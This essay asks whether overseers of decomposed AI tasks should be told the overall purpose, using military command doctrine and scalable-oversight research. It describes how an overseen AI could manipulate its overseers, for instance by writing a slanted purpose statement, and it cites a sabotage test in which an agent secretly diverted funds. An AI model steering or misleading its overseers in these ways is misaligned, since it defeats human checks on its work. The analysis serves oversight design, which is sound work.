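# Should the overseers of subtasks be told the purpose of the whole task?

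## What a subtask overseer does and what it can be told

AI systems now produce more text, code and data than any one person can check. One way to supervise this work is decomposition. A person or an AI model splits the whole task into subtasks, splits those again if they are still too large, and gives each piece to a subtask overseer, a person or model that can judge it alone.

Every overseer needs some instructions, but it is less clear whether they should include the purpose of the whole task, meaning what the work should achieve and why. Armies have argued since the nineteenth century about a similar question, which is how much a junior officer should know of a general's aims.

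### Why split the work

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that human review becomes difficult when an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) acts faster than a person can follow or works outside the reviewer's expertise. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which tasks have no clear standard of success and human judgement makes systematic errors. Deciding whether the next AI model is safe to release is one such task. The answer depends on many experiments, somebody has to interpret each one, and the experts may all err in the same direction.

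Bowkis and colleagues consider decomposition as one remedy. People check the easier subtasks, and their judgements are used to settle the main question. This helps only if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as an open question for AI safety research. Some subtasks stay hard however small they get, such as judging how much one experiment on a specially built test model reveals about a different and more capable model. Existing schemes assume that a single person can give a clear and correct answer to each subtask, but experts may well disagree on a question like that.

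Scalable oversight, the field that studies such schemes, looks for ways to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, as breaking a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. A later project summarised whole books by first summarising their parts. For tasks that are hard to split, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes an alternative to decomposition, which is to keep the task whole and divide the supervision by field of expertise.

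None of this is established practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Evidence about what overseers should know therefore has to come from experiments and from human organisations.

### The task tree

Splitting a task repeatedly produces a tree, with the whole task at the root, at the top, and smaller subtasks at each level below, until each piece is small enough for one overseer to judge. Every task and subtask in the tree has an overseer. Those at the bottom look at the work itself. Those higher up look mostly at the verdicts from below and combine them into a verdict on the larger piece, a step known as recombination. If a task splits into five parts and each part into five more, the tree has 25 pieces at the bottom, five in the middle and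 one at the top, which makes 31 judgements. Only the overseer at the top clearly needs to know what the whole task is for to do its job.

Overseers at the lowest level usually work from a local criterion, a standard for judging a piece only against its own instructions and inputs. "Does this program return the list in alphabetical order?" is a local criterion. A person can apply it without understanding the rest of the project, which is much of the appeal of decomposition. Not all work has such criteria. In comparing methods of supervision, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes that a checker can often verify the steps of a mathematical solution one at a time, but that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks steps that a checker can verify this way.

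Recombination can be simple, as in debate, where AI systems argue over a claim in front of a human judge. The claim breaks down into a chain of deductions, and it holds if every deduction holds. Other cases are harder. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will conclude that the risk is low. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, the risk is much higher than that, even though each overseer may have judged their own paper correctly.

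### A hospital moves its records

An invented example shows how a piece of work can pass its own check and still damage the whole. A hospital uses a team of AI agents to move its patient records from an old database to a new one. The purpose is to let doctors treat patients as safely from the new records as they did from the old. The task splits into exporting the records, cleaning them, loading them, and setting up the screens that doctors will read. One of the smallest pieces of the cleaning is a script, with instructions to remove every field that holds no value and change nothing else.

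The overseer of this piece runs the script on a sample of records. It removes the empty fields and leaves everything else intact, so she approves it, and by the local criterion she is right to do so.

In the old database, however, an empty allergy field meant "not asked". Staff who asked and were told of no allergies typed "none known". The new system shows "none known" for any record that has no allergy field. After the move, the record of a patient who was never asked looks the same as that of a patient with no known allergies, and a doctor may rely on it to prescribe penicillin.

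A fault of this sort is purpose-dependent, meaning that someone can find it only by comparing the piece with the purpose of the whole task. The overseer of the screens may have approved the default display with equally good reason. The overseer above then receives two sound approvals, with no sign of a conflict in either.

Whoever wrote the instructions could have prevented the fault by adding "except in medical fields". Any purpose-dependent fault becomes a local one once somebody foresees it and writes it into the criterion, so the purpose matters most for faults that nobody foresaw. An overseer who knows that doctors will prescribe from these records has a reason to ask what an empty field means, but she would still have to find the answer to catch the fault.

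A comparable loss occurred in an experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. An AI model split tasks into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and passed the others to people. In one task, taken from a set of tests for sabotage by AI agents called SHADE-Arena, an agent was secretly moving funds to an unauthorised account. The model split the case into 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, and answered them all itself with high confidence. None of the subtasks was about whether the agent was acting suspiciously. With logic puzzles, the model translated each statement into formal logic but left out the subtask of solving the puzzle. Xu and colleagues conclude that this kind of delegation helps when a task divides into independent problems and hurts when someone has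 to see it as a whole.

The parallel with the hospital is only partial. No person saw any of the 14 subtasks, so there was no human overseer who could have used a statement of purpose. The purpose was lost earlier, when the model chose the questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) interpret the result the same way in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, and say that preserving an evaluation's aim when it is split into subtasks is still an open problem.

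### Five things an overseer might know

Between a bare instruction and full access to the project there are several stopping points. The overseer of the hospital's script might know, in widening order:

1. The subtask and its criterion: remove the empty fields and change nothing else.
2. The question one level up, which is whether the cleaned records are fit to load into the new database.
3. The purpose of the whole task, which is that doctors should be able to treat patients from the new records as safely as from the old.
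4. What other overseers have found, for example that the export lost no patients, or that a colleague has already approved this script.
5. The stakes of the verdict. The script will run tonight on every record the hospital holds, say, and a rejection would delay the new system by a week.

These kinds of context affect an overseer's judgment in different ways. The question one level up would have been little use against the allergy fault, because records without empty fields load perfectly well. The purpose gives the overseer something to compare the script with. A colleague's approval gives her a conclusion, possibly a wrong one, and a reason to stop looking. She can learn from the stakes how much care the verdict deserves, or how unwelcome a rejection would be, but not where a fault might lie. An overseer told only that "lives depend on this" could still fail to think of allergies.

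Experiments often vary one of the five, and people then cite them in arguments about another. The study by Shi and colleagues could be misused in this way. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions that included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. In one condition, an AI model stated the overall objective, split the question into subtasks, explained why each one mattered, and filled in its own answers wherever it was confident. The most common answer among three people was correct 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. On the questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy was 21.8% with the help and 36.2% without it.

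This result does not establish that knowing the objective makes people worse at catching errors. People in the assisted condition received the objective and the model's answers together, and on one set of questions the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so they were mostly reviewing its conclusions. People in the unassisted condition read the whole question, so they also had a good idea of the objective. Another form of help, which offered three candidate answers with short reasons and did not split the question into subtasks, was associated with a similar drop, from 36.7% to 20.6%. The model's answers are therefore the more likely cause. Even this is uncertain, because the two forms of help used different models and the researchers could not establish that people were assigned to conditions at random.

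No known published experiment has compared subtask overseers who were told the purpose of the whole task with overseers who were not, while keeping everything else the same. All the relevant results come from experiments that varied something similar instead, and how much weight each result deserves depends on how similar it was.

### Three military terms

Armies have long had to decide what to tell people who see only part of an operation, and three of their terms are useful for AI oversight. Mission command means stating the aim and the reason and leaving the method to the subordinate. Detailed command means prescribing what each subordinate does, how and when. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) presents these as the two basic concepts of command. The chapter *Command and Control Theory* in the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996) places them at opposite ends of a spectrum and adds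 that no commander in practice relies entirely on either. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end. It lets subordinates act sensibly without new orders when the plan fails. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) advises keeping it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

In the hospital case, "remove the empty fields and change nothing else" is an order typical of detailed command. A sentence about doctors treating patients safely would be the commander's intent. The comparison is loose, because a subordinate officer acts on the intent, while an overseer judges someone else's work.

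### The tradeoff and the three positions

An overseer who knows more can catch faults that a local criterion misses. But anything an overseer reads could also be used to mislead it, and all of those inputs together are its manipulation surface. That includes a statement of purpose, which somebody has to write. In the procedure that Shi and colleagues tested, the AI model that split the task and proposed the answers also wrote the statement. If the hospital's AI team described the purpose of the migration to the people checking its scripts, those people would be taking part of their standard from the team they were reviewing. The extra material also takes time, since in a tree with 31 overseers, all 31 have to read it and compare their piece with it.

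People who weigh these considerations differently take one of three positions. Some would tell every overseer the purpose of the whole task, in the spirit of mission command. Others would withhold it and limit each overseer to inputs from a small set that people can check beforehand, which makes it a low-bandwidth overseer. A third group would compromise, either by telling overseers only the part of the purpose that bears on their piece or by telling them the purpose only after they have recorded a first verdict.

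## The case for telling: mission command

People who would tell every overseer the purpose of the whole task can draw on more than a century of military thinking. Armies adopted mission command because plans kept failing in ways headquarters had not predicted, and officers who knew only their own orders could not correct the failures. The same reasoning can apply to checking work.

### Where the doctrine came from

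The German name for mission command is *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics". The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The reformers came to believe that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better to threats and opportunities if they could act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders, naming the objective and leaving tactical details to subordinates. The Prussian army used the method in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870 and wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

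Coleman's *Comprehension or Confusion* (1991) quotes Moltke as saying that subordinates must understand the object of an order so that they can still reach it when conditions force them to depart from the order. Moltke also thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more than he can do. But he wanted each headquarters to know only as much of the higher command's intentions as it needed to reach the object. Patterson's history *Commander's Intent* (1995) says that German commanders also worried about security, and feared that officers who knew too much of a plan would be distracted or disheartened when it changed.

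American officers studied the Prussian victories. One of them, Eben Swift, taught at Fort Leavenworth in the 1890s and designed the five-paragraph order that the U.S. Army still uses. The Army's first formal doctrine, published in 1905, drew on his work and gave one paragraph of the order the heading "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". A year later Swift wrote that only the commander's staff needed to know the commander's *future* intentions. Patterson treats that remark as the start of the Army's debate about how much information subordinates need.

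The debate went back and forth for decades. *Initiative and Intent* (Ryan, 1997) describes how officers after the Second World War drew opposite conclusions from the prospect of nuclear war. Some argued that scattered units with unreliable radios would need more initiative than ever. Others argued that scattered units could concentrate quickly only under close control, and their view prevailed in the 1949 edition of Field Manual 100-5, the Army's main operations manual. General William DePuy, who directed the 1976 edition, believed that real initiative was rare and that an organisation worked best when its members were often told, in simple terms, what to do.

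The 1982 edition reversed this. It predicted a battlefield so chaotic that central control would be difficult and sometimes impossible. Coleman recounts that senior generals had agreed in April 1981 to adapt *Auftragstaktik* for these conditions. The manual brought commander's intent back to prominence but did not define it, because the draft's working definition had disappeared after the general behind the new doctrine changed jobs. Officers wrote whatever they thought an intent should be, and Ryan says much of it was bravado. The 1993 edition added a definition built, like the current one, on purpose and end state.

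Intent also has to reach two levels down the chain of command. Ryan describes commanders who begin planning from the intent two levels above them, so that a battalion learns the aim of its division as well as its brigade. The Army's 2019 manual likewise requires soldiers two levels down to remember the intent.

The Army's 1997 staff manual made the statement of broader purpose optional, since some of its writers thought it repeated the reason already given in the mission statement. Ryan considered this a serious mistake. The mission statement explains why a unit has its particular task, while the broader purpose explains what the whole force is trying to achieve. If the task becomes pointless, only the broader purpose can guide the unit. In the hospital example, "remove the empty fields so that the records load cleanly" gives the reason for the script, but that reason would not lead an overseer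 to think about allergies.

Mission command is still current doctrine. The Army's 2019 manual appears to be the latest edition, and an unofficial draft table, U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), still lists it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) adopts mission command but concedes that Air Force operations in recent decades have been centralised at every level, regardless of doctrine. NATO's top-level doctrine, *AJP-01*, now lists mission command among its tenets, and the UK government's short summary, *AJP-01, Allied Joint Doctrine*, stresses that mission command relies on trust and mutual understanding. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that a revised publication on countering weapons of mass destruction now incorporates mission command.

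Armies' adoption of mission command is weak evidence that it works. They changed their minds about it depending on the war they expected to fight, and both sides of the nuclear debate started from the same facts. The reasoning behind the doctrine is easier to assess.

### How knowing the aim helps

A commander plans how to reach an aim and gives each unit a task that will serve it if the plan holds. When something happens that the plan did not allow for, completing the task may no longer help, or the unit may be able to help only by abandoning it. The officer on the spot is usually the first to see what has changed. If he knows only the task, he will probably carry on with it, because he can't tell that it has stopped being useful. Knowing the aim as well lets him check whether the task still serves it and, if not, look for something that does.

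Ryan works through this with an imaginary attack on a line of obstacles. One team provides covering fire, another opens a gap, and a third goes through it. Ryan then upsets the plan in three ways:

- The team that should open the gap is late. The covering team has some ability to do the job and starts on it, and the assault team takes over the covering fire.
- A large enemy force appears on the flank. The plan to open a gap no longer applies, and the officers have to act before their commander can assess the situation.
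- The leading team finds a way around the defences, with a bridge a few kilometres beyond. Taking the bridge could decide the brigade's whole operation.

Knowing the aim matters much less when a team is late, because the officers can manage if they know each team's role and how the roles fit together. But when the flank attack makes the plan irrelevant, or the open route offers something better, they need to know the purpose of the whole operation and the results it depends on. An officer who has been told only about the gap may ignore the bridge, because he does not know that the brigade needs to cross the river.

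A statement of intent is more useful when it names the results wanted. Ryan contrasts an instruction to breach the enemy's defences and destroy his reserve with one to open a flank for the main attack and prevent a counterattack from the west. The second names results, so it still makes sense if the defences turn out to be elsewhere or the reserve never arrives.

Ryan also thinks most initiative is undramatic. It probably occurs more often when the radio is working than when it isn't, in the many small decisions officers make while preparing for a fight and during it. An overseer's ordinary work is more like this than like capturing a bridge, since an overseer who approves one script after another also makes small decisions whose effects add up.

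### What the doctrine requires

None of the manuals treats a statement of purpose as sufficient by itself. The Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and expects commanders to give more freedom to subordinates who have shown they can use it. Trust must be mutual because people are more willing to use their judgement when they believe their commander will support them afterwards. Shared understanding comes from common training and vocabulary, takes time to build and fades unless it is maintained. Coleman takes a similar list from the historian Martin van Creveld: uniform thinking, reliable action, and complete confidence between superiors and subordinates.

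The Army thinks commanders should keep the intent to a brief paragraph, write it themselves, and deliver it in person where they can so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. The Air Force would leave out whatever subordinates can work out for themselves.

Subordinates also need authority to act on the intent, and the Army limits that authority. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer fit the situation. If there is time, they tell their commander what has changed and what they propose to do. Before acting alone, they weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. The commander remains responsible for the result and keeps checking their work.

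Some operations need tighter control. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, while the plan for fighting on the ground can be looser. The Air Force considers mission command unsuitable for nuclear operations and some cyber and space operations, where consistency matters more than initiative. It also accepts that commanders may make decisions themselves when subordinates lack the knowledge to make them. By analogy, the case for telling is weaker when an overseer applies one fixed standard to thousands of similar items, because the overseer's own reading of the purpose might do more harm than good.

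### The argument for overseers

These manuals are meant for officers, but their reasoning applies to decomposition with little change. Whoever splits a task writes the criterion for each piece before anyone has done the work. The criterion is a detailed order to the overseer, because it prescribes what to look at and which result to accept. It can cover only the faults that its writer foresaw. The Army's premise that no plan can account for every possibility applies to plans of inspection too. Some pieces will therefore meet their criterion and still damage the whole, and an overseer who has only the criterion will have no reason to question them.

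The criteria often should be better, and the hospital's next migration will no doubt have one that covers medical fields. But to list every way in which 25 pieces of work might harm the whole, one person would have to do much of the overseers' thinking. If one person could do that, there would have been less need to split the task. Moltke's complaint about commanders who take on everyone else's work applies here too.

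Faults that depend on the purpose also can't simply be left to the overseer at the top of the tree, even though that overseer knows the purpose. To find such a fault, the same person has to know both what the work is for and some particular fact about the piece. At the hospital, that fact was that an empty allergy field meant "not asked". The overseer at the top sees verdicts, and a verdict of "approved" does not contain that fact.

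Lower overseers who don't know the purpose of the whole task can't tell which facts matter, so they would have to report almost everything they noticed to someone at the top who does. That would recreate the pile of material that decomposition was supposed to reduce. Telling them the purpose takes only a paragraph, and the same paragraph will do for everyone. Much of the case for telling is that a purpose is short and known in advance, while the facts that might turn out to matter are numerous and mostly unknown.

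### What the purpose changes at the hospital

Suppose the overseer of the script receives two sentences along with her criterion: "Doctors must be able to treat patients from the new records as safely as from the old. Anything a doctor could learn from an old record must still be clear from the new one." These sentences follow Ryan's advice to name the results the purpose depends on, and they do not mention allergies or empty fields.

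She runs the script and sees it delete the empty allergy field from some of the records, which is correct by her criterion. The second sentence gives her a reason to wonder whether a doctor could have learned anything from the empty field. She does not know, so she asks a nurse who used the old database. The nurse tells her that an empty field meant "not asked", and she sends the script back.

This could go wrong in several ways. She might read the sentences and not make the connection. She might have nobody to ask, or no way to respond except a form with boxes for "pass" and "fail". If the hospital grades her on how closely she follows the criterion, she would be unwise to reject a script that satisfies it. These failures correspond to the conditions that armies attach to mission command, including competence, shared understanding, trust and the authority to depart from an order. A hospital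 that only added the two sentences would have adopted just the easiest part of the doctrine.

Knowing the purpose can also keep an overseer from rejecting work by mistake. If the AI agent writing the script had noticed the problem itself and filled every empty allergy field with "not asked", its script would have broken the instruction to change nothing else. An overseer with only the criterion would have to reject the script, much as an officer who had heard only about the gap would pass up the bridge. An overseer who knew the purpose could see that the change protects patients.

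She should not necessarily approve it, though. The screens may not be able to display the new entry, and the Army's rule is to report first when there is time, so she could hold the script and send her reasons to the overseer above. The same freedom could also let a harmful change through if it came with a plausible explanation, so this benefit depends more on her competence than catching the deleted fields does.

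An overseer can catch some faults with less context. If the export writes dates with the day first and the new database reads them with the month first, she can catch the error by knowing what the next step needs, without being told about doctors and patients. Similarly, knowing the neighbouring roles was enough in the case of Ryan's late team.

### Directing AI agents by intent

Some officers now want to extend mission command to AI. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, argues that the U.S. Department of Defense should treat AI agents as subordinates rather than tools. He bases much of the proposal on a hobby. He runs dozens of agents in his basement that look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers do. He gives them a commander's intent and expects them to keep working when they cannot reach him.

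Nichols bases his claim that agents can receive intent on his own experience of failing at giving it, refining it and eventually learning how. He does not compare agents given an intent with agents given only detailed instructions, and he acknowledges that nobody audits him and that conditions in a basement differ from those on a battlefield.

On competence, he points to test results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He would therefore qualify agents for particular missions instead of trusting a general measure of ability. The same caution makes sense for AI overseers, because a model that can manage a long, difficult project might still miss something as simple as an empty field, whether or not it has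 been told the purpose.

Nichols also warns that agents running on the same model can fail together. Unlike one soldier's bad day, a flaw in a model affects every copy. If all 31 overseers in a tree were copies of one model, they might all misread the purpose in the same way, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that they had understood it correctly.

His subject is agents that act. They buy hardware, and in his proposed pilot units they would begin with intelligence and cyber operations. The older ideas he mentions also involve machines that fight or command, including a proposal from 2000 for a "machine commander" and a British officer's suggestion of promoting a robot to corporal. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, open with a similar scenario, set in 2028, in which an infantry commander directs platoons that mix soldiers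 with autonomous vehicles and attack drones. Experience with agents that act only indirectly supports using intent to guide an overseer that judges other agents' work.

In each of Nichols's ten-person pilot units, five noncommissioned officers would turn the commander's intent into standards and see that the agents carry out the mission. In a task tree, whoever writes the local criteria would do this job. The five officers would know the intent, but anyone who later checked the agents' work against the officers' standards alone would be in the same position as the overseer at the hospital.

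## The case for withholding the purpose

Armies that prefer mission command still use detailed command for some operations, and some of their reasons also apply to overseers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who developed the idea of iterated amplification, proposed limiting what each overseer sees for a different reason, which was to prevent anyone from manipulating the overseer. His argument is the most precise one for withholding the purpose, although he was not writing about statements of purpose.

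### When armies prefer detailed command

The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) calls detailed command "prescriptive command". The force generally prefers mission command, because prescriptive command is slow, works badly when communications fail and can erode trust if commanders use it unnecessarily. But it considers prescriptive command appropriate when a miscalculation could be disastrous, as in a tense period between rival states, and usually necessary for offensive cyber operations. Prescriptive command may also suit emergency relief in a country whose customs the troops do not know.

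Detailed command also helps when many units have to act together in a short time. The U.S. Army's examples are crossing a river and breaching obstacles with several kinds of unit at once, where a unit that improvises may get in another's way. The Australian case study is the 1918 attack on the French village of Hamel, in which Lieutenant General John Monash combined tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft in a way that was new to his corps. He had seen tanks and infantry fail to coordinate in Flanders the year before, so he planned Hamel in detail and visited battalion commanders three levels below him to make sure they understood their roles. Once the fighting began, he insisted that everyone keep to the plan. The corps took the village and the high ground around it in 93 minutes.

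Monash's officers, though, knew what the attack was for and had helped to design it. He had wanted the tanks to lead, but gave way when his subordinates preferred an infantry attack behind a moving artillery barrage. On the day, they were not free to change the plan. An overseer could likewise know the purpose but have to apply the criterion exactly as written.

The need for coordination does give a reason to keep overseers to their criteria. A higher overseer who combines 25 verdicts has to know what each one means. If the overseers below judge by their own reading of the purpose, one approval may mean that a script followed its instructions, and another that a script broke them in a way the overseer thought good for patients. The higher overseer would have to read the reasons behind every verdict to tell which.

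Wilbeck, a U.S. Army major, defended detailed command more broadly in *Command in the Objective Force*. Writing in the early 2000s, he complained that mission command had become almost a dogma in the Army. He thought detailed command had worked for the Romans because their armies were small enough for one commander to see the whole battle. More lethal weapons later forced armies to spread out, and commanders lost that view. Wilbeck expected sensors and shared digital maps to restore it. He recommended detailed command for some operations that needed close synchronisation or a rapid change of plan, provided the commander could see the entire battlefield and redirect units faster than the enemy could act.

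German officers had made a similar case in the late nineteenth century. Under *Befehlstaktik*, the rival of *Auftragstaktik*, subordinates were to follow detailed orders whatever happened. The justification, according to *Understanding Command Approaches*, was that the commander knew the wider context better.

Both arguments depend on someone at the top who knows enough to give the right orders. Whoever splits an AI task knows how the pieces should fit together and may well write a better criterion than an overseer could improvise, but has not seen the finished pieces.

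Inexperience is another reason for tight control. The Australian Defence Force expects new teams and complex missions to need closer supervision, and the U.S. Army tells commanders to consider how well their soldiers are trained and how much they trust one another. A new overseer, or an AI model with no record on this kind of work, might misapply the purpose and reject sound scripts over nonexistent dangers. This is a better reason to limit the overseer's authority than to withhold the purpose, since the overseer cannot learn to apply the purpose without seeing it.

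Secrecy is a reason to withhold the purpose. An officer who does not know the plan cannot reveal it if the enemy captures him, and German commanders worried about this sort of risk when subordinates knew too much. Secrecy also has drawbacks, as Russia found in 2022 after hiding its plan to invade Ukraine from many of the troops who would carry it out. Under the U.S. Army's 1939 field regulations, an order should contain everything a subordinate must know "but nothing more", which leaves open whether he must know the purpose.

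A company might have similar reasons to hide an unannounced product from the contractors who check small parts of it. In AI oversight, however, the greater worry is usually that knowing the purpose might affect an overseer's judgment, rather than that the overseer might leak it.

### Overseers as targets

Many plans for making AI safe use helper systems to train or check a main system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR AI, warns that these plans will fail if the main system exploits its helpers. FAR AI rated this risk as high for scalable oversight, because the main system has a strong incentive to exploit an overseer whose approval it needs and at least a moderate ability to do so. It rated the risk as low to medium for systems that learn by imitating examples, because they have about the same ability but much less incentive.

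An AI judge has measurable biases that a main system could exploit, and people can be exploited too. Christiano's examples include trickery, threats and bugs in the software people use to give their judgements. An AI system that searches hard for ways to win approval may find one of these before it finds a good solution to the task.

He calls an input an attack if it makes an overseer stop cooperating. A cooperative overseer, in his sense, is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions. An attack might be a clever argument that persuades the overseer to sabotage the project.

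Adding more overseers does not solve this, because ten copies of one model will probably all fall for the same persuasive argument. A majority vote would almost never go wrong if each of the ten instead failed at random on one day in a million. In a large system, an overseer who falls for an attack can also pass it on to others. Christiano therefore wanted a way to combine overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. He called this security amplification and first published the idea in 2016.

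### Why smaller pieces could be safer

He hoped that very simple questions could not contain an attack. A misleading philosophical argument or a convincing threat takes some space to set out, and a question like "Is this number larger than that one?" is too short to hold one. If a group can split every complicated question into pieces that simple, no member ever has to read anything dangerous.

To make this precise, Christiano needed a measure of complexity. He imagined producing questions, or queries, at random by many harmless methods, such as typing random characters or asking about events in his own life. Half of the time he would use one particular method, which is to think of a larger query at random, imagine people splitting it up in order to answer it, and take one of the pieces. The complexity of a query is then

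k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where Q is the query and µ(Q), with the Greek letter mu, is the probability that this random process produces it. With logarithms to base 2, the complexity k(Q) comes out in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A query that turns up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. One that turns up once in about a million attempts has a complexity of 20.

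Two values of k matter for the argument. Christiano writes kᴬ for the complexity of the simplest attack that works on a single overseer, and k⁰ for the complexity of the basic queries that nobody can split any further. He has to assume that kᴬ is greater than k⁰, so that the basic queries are all safe. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A query arrives with a complexity of kᴬ or more, so it could contain an attack.
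2. The group splits it, and splits the pieces again, until every piece has a complexity below kᴬ.
3. No attack is that simple, so each overseer reads only safe material.
4. Anyone who wants to attack the group needs something more complex than the simplest attack on one overseer.

The same method can then combine several groups into a larger one, which should be harder still to attack.

Step 2 works only if splitting a query makes it simpler, which depends on how much a piece reveals about the query it came from. Each larger query splits into N pieces. Many different larger queries, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, might produce the same piece, Q′, and the sum of their probabilities is Σµ(Qᵢ).

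The random process can reach Q′ by choosing the splitting method, which it does half the time, then landing on one of these larger queries, and then taking Q′ from among its N pieces. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a minimum for µ(Q′):

µ(Q′) ≥ ½ × Σµ(Qᵢ) × 1/N = Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The piece Q′ is simpler than the original query Q if it is more probable, meaning µ(Q′) > µ(Q). The formula guarantees this whenever Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the larger queries that could have produced the piece. This condition means that someone who sees only the piece has little chance of guessing Q.

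If each query splits into 16 pieces, 2N is 32, so the original's share must be less than 1 in 32. Since 32 is 2⁵, each piece must leave out about 5 bits of information about the query it came from.

Suppose the original query has a complexity of 40 bits, so its probability is 2⁻⁴⁰, and 1,024 equally likely queries would all have produced the same piece. Their combined probability is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰, or 2⁻³⁰. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁵, so the piece has a complexity of at most 35 bits, five fewer than the original. If only four queries could have produced the piece, their combined probability is 2⁻³⁸, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻⁴³. The formula then guarantees only that the piece has a complexity of at most 43 bits, so the piece might be no simpler than the original query.

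Christiano gives the example of an overseer who looks up when some event happened. Someone might need the date to work out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, or for many other reasons, and the overseer doesn't know which.

He did not think this was the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one, but the general idea does not depend on the exact definition. An attacker who controls the large question makes many choices in composing it, and splitting the question protects an overseer by discarding most of those choices before she reads her piece.

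### How much an overseer could read

Christiano estimated the safe limit by asking how many queries people could test. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week will produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people will produce about two million. He thought people deliberately looking for attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as random sampling would. A team of ten could therefore do the equivalent of checking about 100 million random queries in a year.

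He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ possible queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. These are guesses, and nobody has tested them.

William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, converted the range into more familiar quantities:

| What the overseer may read | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
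|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already allow 10⁸ combinations. Ordinary text can be longer because most word combinations are not English, and each word is partly predictable from the ones before it.

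Saunders used these figures to separate two ideas of an overseer that readers of Christiano had been confusing. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and may look at as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer passes anything outside her small approved set to other overseers without looking at it. With a set that small, people could in principle write down her answer to every possible input beforehand and replace her with the list. Saunders recommends testing whether a collection of such lists could do a job, because if none could, low-bandwidth overseers could not do it either.

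### What a statement of purpose gives back

Christiano's security argument counts against telling overseers the purpose, although he does not draw that conclusion himself. Splitting a task makes each piece safer by hiding the larger question, and stating the purpose reveals it again. An overseer who has to find the date of an event no longer has to guess among 1,024 possibilities if told that the whole task is to decide whether the event caused the Great Depression. That statement may restore all 10 bits of information that the split discarded.

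The two sentences the hospital gave its overseer have the same problem. They total 34 words, near the top of Saunders's range. If an attacker could write any 34 words of ordinary English there, the overseer could receive any of about 10²⁷ different texts before reading a line of the script.

But the risk depends on who chooses the words. If the hospital's managers write the two sentences before the work starts and every overseer receives the same text, an attacker can't choose any of the wording. An overseer who could receive 10⁸ different inputs can still receive only 10⁸, each preceded by the same 34 words. The managers can also test their overseers with the statement attached, just as they would without it. A fixed statement from people the hospital trusts therefore adds almost nothing an attacker can use directly.

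This changes if the AI that splits the task also writes the statement, as in the procedure that Shi and colleagues tested. Even if there were only 32 acceptable ways to describe the purpose, the AI's choice among them could carry 5 bits, as much as each piece had to lose in the 16-way split. If the AI can write freely, its 10²⁷ possible statements increase the number of possible inputs to the overseer from 10⁸ to 10³⁵, well beyond the size that Christiano considered unsafe.

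An AI could take advantage of this without lying. It could tell the overseer, perhaps truthfully, that the hospital wants a compact database with no redundant fields. If she checked the script against that purpose, she would be more confident in approving the deletion of empty allergy fields than if she had seen only the criterion.

Asking a person to approve the AI's draft would help, but the AI would still decide which drafts that person saw. The purpose can also change as it passes down the tree, if each level rewords it for the level below. Armies have a similar problem, and their rule is that the commander writes the statement of purpose himself. The U.S. Army's manual quotes Field Marshal William Slim, a British commander in the Second World War, who let others write the rest of his orders but always drafted the paragraph on intention himself, because it should govern everything else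 in the order. Whoever writes the statement for overseers also decides what the overseers will look for, which is a further reason for a person to write it.

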